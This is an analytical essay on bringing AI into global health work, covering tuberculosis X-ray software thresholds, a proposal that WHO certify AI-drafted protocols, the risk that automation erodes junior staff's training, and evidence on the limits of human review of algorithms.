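Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran software on the X-rays of 93,319 patients at 39 hospitals and health centres in Yichang, in central China, and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. Laboratories had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of these patients. The table shows how several ways of dividing the work would have performed.

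| Who decides | X-rays that radiologists read | Confirmed cases flagged | People flagged per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 93,319 | 70 | 10 |
| Software alone | 0 | 229 | 59 |
| Software alone, only scores above 0.75 | 0 | 189 | 24 |
| Software and radiologist must agree | 93,319 | 70 | 9 |
| Radiologists check what the software flags | 13,515 | 70 to 229 | Depends on the radiologists |

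If the programme had required a radiologist to agree with the software, it would have missed 159 of the 229 patients the software found. It would also have spared about 12,700 people without confirmed tuberculosis a further test. But raising the software's threshold to 0.75 would have avoided most of those tests and still found nearly three times as many patients as the radiologists did.

The comparison is probably unfair to the radiologists. They were writing general reports, and Jiang and colleagues counted a case as flagged only if a term such as "tuberculosis" appeared in the conclusions. A radiologist who wrote "infection, further tests advised" would have missed the case by this measure, even if the report led to the diagnosis. All 273 patients received their diagnosis within six months of the X-ray, so the software would only have sped up their diagnosis. Radiologists who could see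 the software's scores might also have agreed with it more often.

### Who sets the threshold

The software gives each X-ray a score, usually between 0 and 1. A lower threshold finds more patients but requires more sputum tests. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, measured this trade-off among 52,835 people in Uganda. They estimated that at 0.5, the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the software detected 79% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of people without the disease. At 0.1, it detected 90% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of people without the disease.

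Suppose a programme in a similar population screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. With a threshold of 0.5, it needs about 590 sputum tests to find 79 of them. With a threshold of 0.1, it needs about 1,710 to find 90. Finding each additional patient takes roughly 100 more tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a test, the laboratory's capacity and what else the money could buy, so someone has to make that judgement however accurately the X-rays are read.

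A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on the X-rays of 774 people in South Africa. At a threshold of 0.5, one product caught 89% of cases and two caught fewer than half. Another product, CAD4TB, scores images from 0 to 100. In an earlier evaluation, the same version had caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50. In South Africa it caught only 64% at that threshold, and the threshold had to be lowered to 3 to catch 90%.

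WHO therefore considers it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population. Full calibration takes a lot of work. Qin and colleagues followed WHO's calibration toolkit and calculated that they needed at least 138 confirmed cases. Where 1% of people have tuberculosis, a programme would have to X-ray and test about 13,800 people to find that many. It could collect cases from clinics instead, but people who seek care often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

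Many programmes will choose something cheaper. Training slides from the Stop TB Partnership, which supports national tuberculosis programmes, list four strategies for choosing a threshold. In the simplest, "set and forget", a programme takes a threshold from the literature or past experience and keeps it for the whole project. Mozambique's national programme adopted the manufacturer's default of 0.5 until it could calibrate locally, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. That may be a reasonable start, but until the programme calibrates, the manufacturer has in effect decided how many patients the programme will miss. The Stop TB Partnership also notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a health ministry that wants a different one has to ask the manufacturer to change it.

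### Hossain's proposal for WHO

Hossain describes a health ministry official who gives an AI assistant WHO's published guidelines and gets a usable draft of a national protocol before lunch. Two years earlier, she would have needed help from WHO staff or a consultant, or had to wait for the next WHO mission. He expects governments to ask why they should pay WHO for documents they can produce themselves. Because WHO cannot compete with AI on cost, he wants it to "become the body that certifies whether the AI got it right".

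Some of his evidence is well documented. WHO's base budget for 2026–27 is $4.267 billion, 9% less than in the previous two years. Member states have also approved two consecutive 20% increases in their fixed dues. The increases fit his argument poorly because governments agreed to them while AI was getting better at the work in question. Governments may be paying for something other than documents, which would support his advice but weaken his warning.

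He labels the rest as his own projection. He names no ministry that has drafted a protocol this way and cites no test of the result. He expects staff to use AI individually until 2027, then agents to run whole workflows until about 2029. After that, in his scenario, countries produce their own health intelligence and WHO's value as a producer "approaches zero". The claim that AI will replace 80–90% of WHO jobs rests on his working assumption, which is higher than published estimates. He thinks the claim is plausible for routine tasks but wrong for the functions that justify WHO's existence.

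He also estimates that WHO could save between $202 million and $488 million a year by 2030. WHO's projected spending for 2026–27 works out at about $595 million a year on contractors and consultants and $535 million on other staff costs. His range matches these calculations, in millions of dollars:

0.25 × 595 + 0.10 × 535 ≈ 202

0.55 × 595 + 0.30 × 535 ≈ 488

The spending figures come from a WHO staffing paper, but Hossain chose the percentages for illustration. He does not deduct what WHO would pay for the AI or for the people who certify its work. He also warns that any saving could backfire, because it would show governments that they could save the same money at home.

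### Four conditions for handing over a task

The case for replacing a person, in either example, depends on four premises. They can also serve as conditions for handing over any other task:

- People can separate the task from the work around it, so that whoever takes the next step needs only the result.
- They can measure how well the machine does it, on cases like those it will meet.
- Someone or something catches its errors before they do much harm.
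- The people it frees move to work that needs judgement.

Reading an X-ray for tuberculosis is unusually easy to separate from other work, because the software takes an image and returns a score. But a radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice a tumour, and WHO's panel had no data on whether the software could tell diseases apart. This matters little at a screening tent in a market, where most people would otherwise have had no X-ray, but it matters more in a clinic, where a patient with a cough still needs a diagnosis if the software finds no sign of tuberculosis. A clinic therefore needs someone to take over the case when the score is low, whereas a screening tent can usually send people home.

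Writing a protocol is harder to separate from the work around it. An official who adapts a guideline by hand has to find out which drugs are in stock, which clinics can do blood tests and who will object. When she writes "refer the patient to the nearest laboratory", she may realise that one province has none. An AI assistant can write the same sentence without anyone checking whether every province has a laboratory. Formatting and translation are easier to hand over once someone has decided what the protocol should require.

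### Measuring a score and measuring a protocol

Laboratory results provide a nearly definitive check on the X-ray software and reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. Qin and colleagues found that the widely used product qXR correctly cleared 87% of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37% of those who had. Scars from the old disease probably cause these errors, as they do in human readers. Programmes can therefore plan for more sputum tests among former patients or set a different threshold for them.

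Measurements have to be repeated as the software changes. WHO's panel reviewed version 2 of qXR, Sung and colleagues tested version 3.2, and the clinic in Mozambique used version 4.0. WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory tests after the initial calibration.

A national protocol has no answer key, because two competent committees could write different protocols that both work. WHO could still test parts of one. For example, it could take 300 doses, age limits and drug interactions from its own guidelines and count how many an AI assistant reproduces correctly. The assistant might well get nearly all of them right.

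But a protocol can be wrong even if every fact in it has a good source. Suppose an AI assistant drafts a national protocol for tuberculosis screening and sets the CAD4TB threshold at 50, citing the evaluation in which that threshold detected 90% of cases. If the country's population resembles the South African sample, the programme will miss 36 of every 100 people with tuberculosis instead of 10. A certifier in Geneva who compared the draft with the literature would find nothing to correct, because the product, version and figure are all correct. Only local data would reveal the mistake.

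### Errors that nobody catches

The sputum test catches most of the software's false alarms, which lead to an extra test and a few anxious days. It can't find the patients the software misses, because people with low scores aren't tested. In Uganda, 43,886 people scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum. If one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis, as Sung and colleagues assumed, the programme missed about 44 patients. If three in 1,000 did, it missed about 132, compared with the 382 it found. Under the higher assumption, the estimated share of cases caught at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 79% to 66%.

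A human reader would not solve this problem, because nobody tests the people whose X-rays she calls normal either. In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a survey in rural South Africa, a radiologist judged the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis normal. Most of the 99 had no symptoms and were sent for testing only because of the software's score. A better remedy is to test a random sample of people who score below the threshold, like checking a sample of the articles that outbreak filters discard. If one in 1,000 of these people had tuberculosis, a programme would need 3,000 tests to find three cases on average.

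The laboratory test can also be wrong. In a Nigerian screening programme described in *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, staff followed up people with very high software scores whose single sputum sample had tested negative, and found 11 more cases. A programme can therefore use the software and the test to check each other, but only if it investigates disagreements instead of automatically trusting the laboratory.

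No test can confirm that an AI-drafted protocol is correct. If it halves a child's dose by mistake, every nurse who follows it will give too little. A pharmacist may notice the error, or someone monitoring treatment results may find it months later. The main protection is for an expert to read the protocol before publication, but handing over the task was meant to make that review unnecessary.

A ministry can create a later check by introducing the protocol in stages. If it used the protocol in ten of 100 districts for three months and compared the results with those of the other 90, a mistake would affect far fewer patients. This would work better for common diseases than for rare ones, because three months might bring too few patients with a rare disease to reveal anything. It would also take much longer than a morning, but the ministry would keep most of the time saved in drafting.

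### Where the freed time goes

In Yichang, radiologists who checked only what the software flagged would have read 85% fewer X-rays. They could have spent that time on difficult images and other diseases. In a district with no radiologist, the software frees nobody's time and gives the laboratory more work. The Yichang software flagged 20 times as many people as the radiologists had. If the laboratory cannot test them all, patients will wait for a test instead of a reading, and a health ministry that buys the software without paying for more tests may gain little.

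Hossain expects the people who remain at WHO to concentrate on judgement and accountability. WHO would have to keep those people, but its headcount is already falling for lack of money. A manager who has to close a funding gap will probably end a translator's contract rather than retrain the translator as a certifier. Hossain recognises this risk and urges staff to insist that WHO reinvest the savings.

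### 194 ministries drafting alone

One objection to Hossain is that 194 ministries, each drafting with its own AI assistant, would produce inconsistent and sometimes wrong guidance. He considers this the strongest point in WHO's favor. He cites a warning from Alain Labrique, WHO's director of data, digital health, analytics and AI, that imported models are typically trained on data that do not represent the people they are meant to serve.

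Some inconsistency is useful, since a country with few laboratories should have a different protocol from one with many. Inconsistency is harmful when it has no local reason, as when a family that crosses a border receives a different dose of the same drug for the same illness. If 5% of ministries' drafts contained a serious error, about ten of the 194 countries would publish one. If WHO instead wrote a single protocol for everyone, with a 1% chance of a serious error, the expected number of affected countries would be about two, although any such error would affect all 194. Separate drafting carries a similar risk, because if most ministries use the same few AI models, they may all publish the same mistake.

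Hossain's answer is certification, for which WHO's approval of X-ray software is a useful precedent. WHO invited manufacturers to submit products in 2024, had an independent body test them, and announced the results in June 2025. But one approved product can serve dozens of countries, while each national protocol serves only one. If 194 countries each submitted ten protocols a year and each protocol took an expert five days to review, WHO would need about 44 full-time reviewers. WHO could probably afford them, but it would have more trouble finding 44 people who know each country's clinics well enough to notice when a threshold supported by the literature is wrong for those clinics.

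WHO could instead certify the AI assistants that ministries use, by testing them on questions with known answers, and leave local matters to reviewers in each country. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the models changed.

WHO would also have to keep writing guidelines. The official in Hossain's example gets a usable draft because WHO has already weighed the evidence and published its conclusions. If WHO stopped, AI assistants would be adapting increasingly outdated guidelines, and certifiers would have no current standard to apply. Hossain probably doesn't want WHO to stop, since he wants governments to protect its "global-public-good core". His proposal is more convincing if WHO keeps deciding what good care is and hands over much of the adapting, formatting and translating.

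Even then, ministries might not ask for the certificate. WHO's approval of X-ray software has some force because funders can refuse to pay for products that lack it. A ministry that drafts its own protocol isn't buying a product, so funders have no purchase to refuse. If it has few experts and is facing an outbreak, it may publish the draft the same afternoon.

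## The case for keeping the routine work that teaches judgement

A protocol that a ministry publishes quickly will eventually reach a district where it doesn't fit, and somebody there has to notice. Reda Sadki of The Geneva Learning Foundation fears that health bodies and ministries are cutting the jobs in which people learn to notice such problems. He makes this argument in *Artificial intelligence for global health* (2026), a reply to Hossain. He takes the underlying theory from Lovett's *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a conceptual paper that treats a profession's experts as a shared resource, like a fishery, which every employer uses and none has to replenish.

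### How routine work produces experts

Suppose a junior epidemiologist spends two years compiling weekly measles reports from 60 districts, with a senior colleague reviewing her work. She learns that one district always reports zero cases at harvest time because the clerk who sends the figures is in the fields. Ten years later, when an AI summary shows that measles in that district has fallen to zero, she phones the clinic to check. Someone who had only ever read finished summaries would confirm that the zero matched the database and accept it.

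Lovett calls the colleague's check surface validation, which means looking for inconsistencies, bad formatting and obvious nonsense. The phone call comes from substantive validation, which takes enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a plausible error. People acquire that knowledge mostly at work, not in courses, by struggling with gradually harder problems under supervision. Employers rarely planned this training, which was a by-product of hiring juniors to compile reports.

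AI weakens the reason for hiring juniors, because compiling, translating and drafting are among the tasks it does most cheaply. It can also interfere with the learning of juniors who are still hired. If software compiles the reports and a junior only approves them, she may get through as much work as a senior colleague without learning about local circumstances such as the harvest.

An employer that cuts a junior post keeps the savings, but other employers bear most of the cost. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year and does $80,000 worth of work, so training her is free. If software can do the same work for $10,000, keeping her costs an extra $70,000 a year, or $350,000 over five years. Her expertise will later be worth $1 million to whoever employs her, but if she has a one-in-five chance of staying, her present employer can expect to get back only $200,000. Cutting the post therefore saves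 that employer money but costs health bodies as a whole $650,000.

The loss also takes a long time to show. Suppose a field has 100 experts, each of whom trained for ten years and then works for 20. Five retire every year, and five newly trained juniors replace them. If employers halve their intake of juniors today, the number of experts stays at 100 for ten years and then falls to 75 over the next ten. Even if employers restored the intake in year ten, when the number started to fall, it would still drop to 75, because the new juniors would not be ready until year 20.

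Lovett expects shortages to appear between 2030 and 2045, and acknowledges that this is a prediction. Sadki cites Lovett but gives the range as 2035 to 2045, without explaining the later start. Such shortages would complicate Hossain's plan to make WHO a certifier of AI-written guidance, because certification consists almost entirely of substantive validation.

### WHO's cuts and their cause

Sadki sees the pattern in WHO's staffing, which fell by 9% during 2025. The larger reported figures, from 22% to 28%, are projections for mid-2026 from a WHO report to its member states. *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025) gives the projected cuts by grade. P1 is the most junior professional grade and D2 is the most senior director grade.

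| Group | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 9,457 to 8,569 | December 2024 to December 2025 |
| All staff, projected | To about 7,360 | By mid-2026 |
| P1 and P2, projected | Down 37% | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| P3, projected | Down nearly a third (283 posts) | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| P4, projected | Down 342 posts | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| D2, projected | Down 42% (27 of 65 posts) | January 2025 to June 2026 |
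| Contracts with consultants and other non-staff | 12,965 to 9,937 | 2024 to 2025 |

It is not clear whether the projected cuts happened as planned, since the latest tables on WHO's *Workforce data* page are from December 2025. Hossain, the source of the non-staff figures, also calculates that consultants' working time fell by a quarter between comparable periods. In November 2025, WHO employees complained to Fletcher that the organisation was cutting staff and sparing consultants, but Hossain's later figures suggest that it cut consultants faster than staff.

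Budget cuts could explain all of this without AI. In a letter to staff, WHO's Director-General linked about 600 departures from headquarters to a 21% reduction in the 2026–27 budget, according to Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva*. The United States had stopped paying, and in late 2025 WHO was still $1.05 billion short for those two years. Hossain himself says budget pressure alone could have produced the numbers.

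Sadki accepts this but replies that the loss of expertise is the same whatever the motive. That is true, but the motive matters for the remedy, because restricting AI would not bring back posts that WHO can't afford. AI is more likely to matter later, if WHO's finances recover and it has to choose between hiring juniors again and leaving their work to software.

Sadki also slightly oversimplifies the changes at WHO. He sets the cuts in junior posts beside rises of 29% and 31% in the two director grades, but in Hossain's article those rises cover 2017 to 2025. In the current round, WHO planned to cut a larger share of its D2s than of its P1s and P2s. It also expected the share of staff aged 30 to 49 to rise slightly, from 49% to 51%. WHO is losing senior people who could teach junior staff, along with many of the posts in which people learn.

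### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Evidence that AI itself is removing junior work comes from other employers. Lovett relies mainly on a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, who used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the same economists put the gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

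The 16% is a relative decline, which can also mean that jobs in exposed occupations grew more slowly than others, so Lovett goes too far in describing it as positions that no longer exist. But the difference between age groups is what the theory predicts, and it has lasted for several years.

The evidence from other countries is weaker. Lovett cites a Danish study that found no effect on workers' earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI, although an average could hide losses among the youngest workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The decline in those jobs suggests that something besides AI is making it harder for young Canadians to find work.

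None of these studies covers international health bodies. Lovett expects medicine to lose expertise more slowly than software or finance, because regulators require supervised practice and mistakes are visible. Public health is probably somewhere in between. Sadki points to field epidemiology programmes, in which mentors train people on the job and graduates then mentor the next group. He thinks this kind of training gets weaker closer to the patient, and that district health workers get little more than an occasional workshop. If he is right, ministries that let AI take over district reporting could do more damage, with less scrutiny, than WHO does by cutting P1 posts.

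Employment figures would also not show when junior staff keep their jobs but learn nothing from them. To find that out, someone has to test how well people do the work without the AI.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known study of this kind, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date.

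The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre to let the doctors get used to the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

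But the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was also uneven, with the five women among the 19 doctors accounting for about two-thirds of it.

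The results from days with AI raise a further doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have kept the rate at least as high as before. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both rates. The doctors could also have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully even when it was on.

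Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

A larger trial in Norway found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

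The Norwegians tested doctors after the AI had been removed for good, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so it does not rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish conditions are closer to those of a health body that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon.

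A third study followed 53 doctors for three years, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors can improve through practice alone over three years, which could hide some harm from the software.

Lovett's argument depends more on people who are still learning. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was about the same as the first. This suggests that the doctors found more polyps with AI but learned nothing lasting from it, though the evidence is weak because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

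An experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which Lovett cites, had a similar result in a different setting. People did better on a task while they had AI, but had no significant advantage when they later worked alone. Lovett takes this as a sign that AI undermines independent ability. But the result doesn't show that AI left them worse off, and it is equally compatible with AI having no effect on learning. The theory is about people who have AI from their first day, and neither study tested them. Even the less experienced Norwegians had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

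### Calculators, better training and better AI

People have given up skills to machines before and usually gained from it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compare AI with calculators and autopilots. They prefer the term "skill reallocation" because a doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps can spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the machine is absent, faulty or misleading.

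An accountant can forget long division without much risk because a calculator almost never gives a plausible wrong answer. But a pilot sometimes has to take over from the autopilot, and Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy reliance on automation weakened pilots' manual flying. Formatting a table for a WHO report is like long division, so staff don't need to keep practising it. Reading raw reports from 60 districts is closer to flying, because staff may still need the skill and could lose it by relying heavily on AI tools.

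That distinction supports another objection, that employers can design better training than routine work ever provided. Suppose a junior spends 30 hours a week on formatting and chasing missing forms, and ten on working out what the figures mean. If AI takes over the 30 hours, she could do three times as much interpretation and still have ten hours left. Lovett accepts that the effect of AI depends on how employers organise the work, and thinks people can learn from it if they have to attempt the task themselves before questioning the AI's answer. Lovett cites a trial in which doctors made better diagnoses when they had to engage with the AI's reasoning. The trial shows a good way to use AI, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better afterwards when working without it.

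Designed training also costs money, whereas junior staff used to learn as a by-product of routine work. An employer that cuts a junior post because it can't recover the $350,000 is unlikely to spend the same money on a training scheme.

The most serious objection is that AI may need less checking by the time today's juniors are experts. Lovett assumes that it will still need human oversight, and says that otherwise the problem will be lost jobs instead of lost expertise. A junior hired in 2026 may take until 2036 to become an expert, and AI is improving much faster than that. Even the zero at harvest time may not need a person to spot it. Software with ten years of reports could detect that the district reports nothing every autumn, although it could not identify the reason unless somebody had recorded where the clerk was.

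Nobody can confidently predict which errors AI will still make in 2036, so keeping junior posts is reasonable insurance. At an extra $70,000 each, 100 posts would cost $7 million a year, or about 0.3% of WHO's base budget. That is cheap if there is even a modest chance the world will need the experts these posts would train. The case for keeping thousands of them is much weaker.

### Ways to keep people learning

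Lovett suggests bringing in AI only after juniors have learned to do a task alone, and reserving some work for them to do without it. In an outbreak team with four juniors, each could assess three signals a day before seeing the AI's assessment. At 20 minutes a signal, this would take each an hour. A supervisor who discussed one signal with each junior for ten minutes would spend 40 minutes. The juniors should also hear what the country's investigation found, because otherwise they could repeat the same mistake for years. WHO may find the supervisor's time the hardest part to provide, given how many P4s it planned to lose.

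For people who already have the skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing this. After the software arrived, they performed 47% of their examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the decline. Practice may need to include feedback on what people missed, which an ordinary day without AI doesn't provide. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

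Health bodies can at least check whether their staff are losing the ability to work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with AI and without it separately, since a good combined result can hide a decline in what people can do alone. A team needs about 200 test cases in each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of errors that analysts catch unaided. For a team of five, that is 40 cases per person in each round, which is manageable once a year.

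Sadki favours peer review, in which health workers assess each other's analyses against a set of criteria. He calls it an apprenticeship in substantive validation and thinks it can reach districts that will never have enough mentors. In a programme in Nigeria, 4,300 health workers produced more than 400 analyses of the causes of local problems in four weeks, and found that their first assumptions had been wrong. He estimates that it cost about 90% less than conventional technical assistance. More than half the participants kept working together after the funding ended.

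These figures come from an organisation that runs such programmes, and they measure activity more than skill. There was about one analysis for every 11 participants, so many participants cannot have written one unless most worked in groups. Sadki does not report whether participants later caught more errors than colleagues who had not taken part. Peers may also share a misconception. If everyone in a region believes a district reporting no cases is healthy, ten reviewers will approve the same mistake, so experts need to do at least some of the reviews. A fair test would give participants and non-participants the same 20 flawed protocols and count the errors each group found.

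Sadki also wants institutions to publish what they automate, what work they protect because people learn from it, and why, before they count the savings. He argues that staff who fear for their jobs will otherwise hide their use of AI, since disclosing it would mean documenting their own redundancy. WHO's list of permitted uses would be a natural place for such a statement. The list currently allows staff to use AI for first drafts, with no distinction between directors and people in their first year.

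A statement would be easier to enforce if it contained numbers. WHO could promise, for example, to keep 100 P1 and P2 posts and to have juniors make the first assessment of one signal in ten. Member states could check each year whether WHO had done so, which they could not do with a promise to "value human expertise".

WHO would still have to pay for the posts, and much of its money is reserved for purposes that donors choose. In 2025, donors gave $2.5 billion in voluntary contributions towards its programme budget, and only 8% of that was fully flexible or tied to a broad theme, according to Think Global Health (2026). A donor who pays for a measles campaign has little reason to pay for a junior to spend two years learning to read measles reports, especially if the junior may then leave for another organisation. The money would probably have to come from member states' dues, or from several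 health bodies that agreed to train juniors together and accept that some would end up working for the others.

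## The case that human review alone is a weak safeguard

Health bodies that paid to train more juniors would still be relying on them to catch machines' mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot do this, and that policies that assume otherwise make faulty software look safe. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a single output, such as whether to follow a tool's advice about one defendant, rather than control over the system as a whole.

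### What the policies ask of people

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

A law against fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because it no longer applies once a person clicks "approve". Reviewers with discretion have more power, but they often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode a tool's advice to release defendants, and so detained more people. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. Several call for reviewers to understand the software, but in studies that Green cites, explanations made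 people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction. This applies less to health bodies that use AI mainly for speed. For example, an officer who checks an AI draft of her own trip report knows more about the trip than the software does.

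However, staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and police forces, and all of it predates today's language models, so experiments in medicine are a better guide for health bodies.

Green's second criticism, that oversight policies legitimise bad tools, does not depend on exact error rates. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they could depart from it. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. A health ministry makes the same mistake if it doubts an outbreak model but buys it anyway because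 an epidemiologist will review the results.

### Justify the tool first

Green would require the institution to justify a tool before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The institution would first write a report on whether the tool crosses a "red line", how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is. Finding duplicate reports needs little discretion, so accurate software can do it mostly by itself. Advising on whether to close a border needs a great deal, so people should do it alone if the tool is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone until tests showed that the tool improved their decisions. Developers would run those tests first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool.

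The public, or a body that answers to it, would then approve or reject the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

WHO has no electorate, but its member states could fill this role through its Executive Board. The board normally meets only twice a year, and suppliers update their models more often. So the board would probably have to approve a use and the tests each new version must pass, and leave the testing to staff.

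### The nearest person takes the blame

A weak reviewer can still be convenient to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, a known problem on that model, and the airline had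 not yet replaced them on this plane.

Suppose a health officer has half an hour to sign a risk assessment that AI has drafted from 200 reports. The draft rates the risk of cross-border spread as low, but an earlier filtering tool had discarded the only report of cases at a bus station across the border. Ten days later, the neighbouring country's capital has an outbreak. The assessment carries only the officer's name, not those of the managers who chose the filtering tool and gave her half an hour. An inquiry can truthfully say that she could have asked for the discarded reports and did not.

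Elish notes that operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Its operators had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. The health officer is more exposed to blame, because an outbreak makes news at once and she had some chance of noticing the problem.

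Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. But a health body could reduce the unfairness by recording on each assessment which tools it used, who approved those tools and how long the officer had to review it.

### Oversight at several levels

One reply to Green is that human review often fails because nobody has designed it properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into detecting a problem, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. People at three levels go through these steps at different speeds. One of the paper's examples is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding.

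| | Radiologist, on each scan | Safety team, weekly or monthly | Regulators and compliance officers, at audits or after incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares the software's flags with the images | Looks for clusters of overrides and incidents | Read audits and reports of harm |
| Assess | Could this error harm the patient now? | Is the fault likely to recur? | Does the tool still meet the terms of its approval? |
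| Decide | Whether to override | Whether to restrict or retrain the tool | Whether to enforce the rules |
| Intervene | Corrects the report or asks a colleague | Suspends the tool for the affected uses and tells the supplier | Order changes or withdraw approval |

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and the software that reads its images starts to miss small bleeds. In a month, twelve radiologists each catch one miss and correct the report, but none of them can see a pattern from a single case. The safety team sees that 11 of the 12 misses came from the new scanner, which takes only a quarter of the scans, and suspends the software on that scanner.

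But the team learned of the fault only because the radiologists noticed the bleeds. If the radiologists had trusted the software, the team would have had no overrides to count. The team also needs evidence that does not depend on the radiologists, such as later scans of patients who came back with worse symptoms.

This reply supports much of Green's argument, since the safety team's work is close to the institutional oversight that Green recommends. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to four fields. This suggests that people can use the template, but it doesn't show that the template prevents harm. They acknowledge that oversight can become symbolic, and that reviewing outputs in real time may not be feasible when several AI agents work together. At WHO, outbreak analysts could fill the first level, and a team that measures what the filters lose could fill the second. The third level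 is harder to fill, because no outside regulator appears to approve the tools that WHO uses on its own reports.

### The person who notices a change

Removing a weak reviewer can also remove the only person who knows that circumstances have changed. Suppose reported dengue cases in one province fall by half in a week, and an AI tool drafts a statement that the outbreak is waning. The reviewing officer phoned the province that morning and knows that the nurses are on strike and the clinics are closed, but if she has been removed from the process, the statement goes out anyway.

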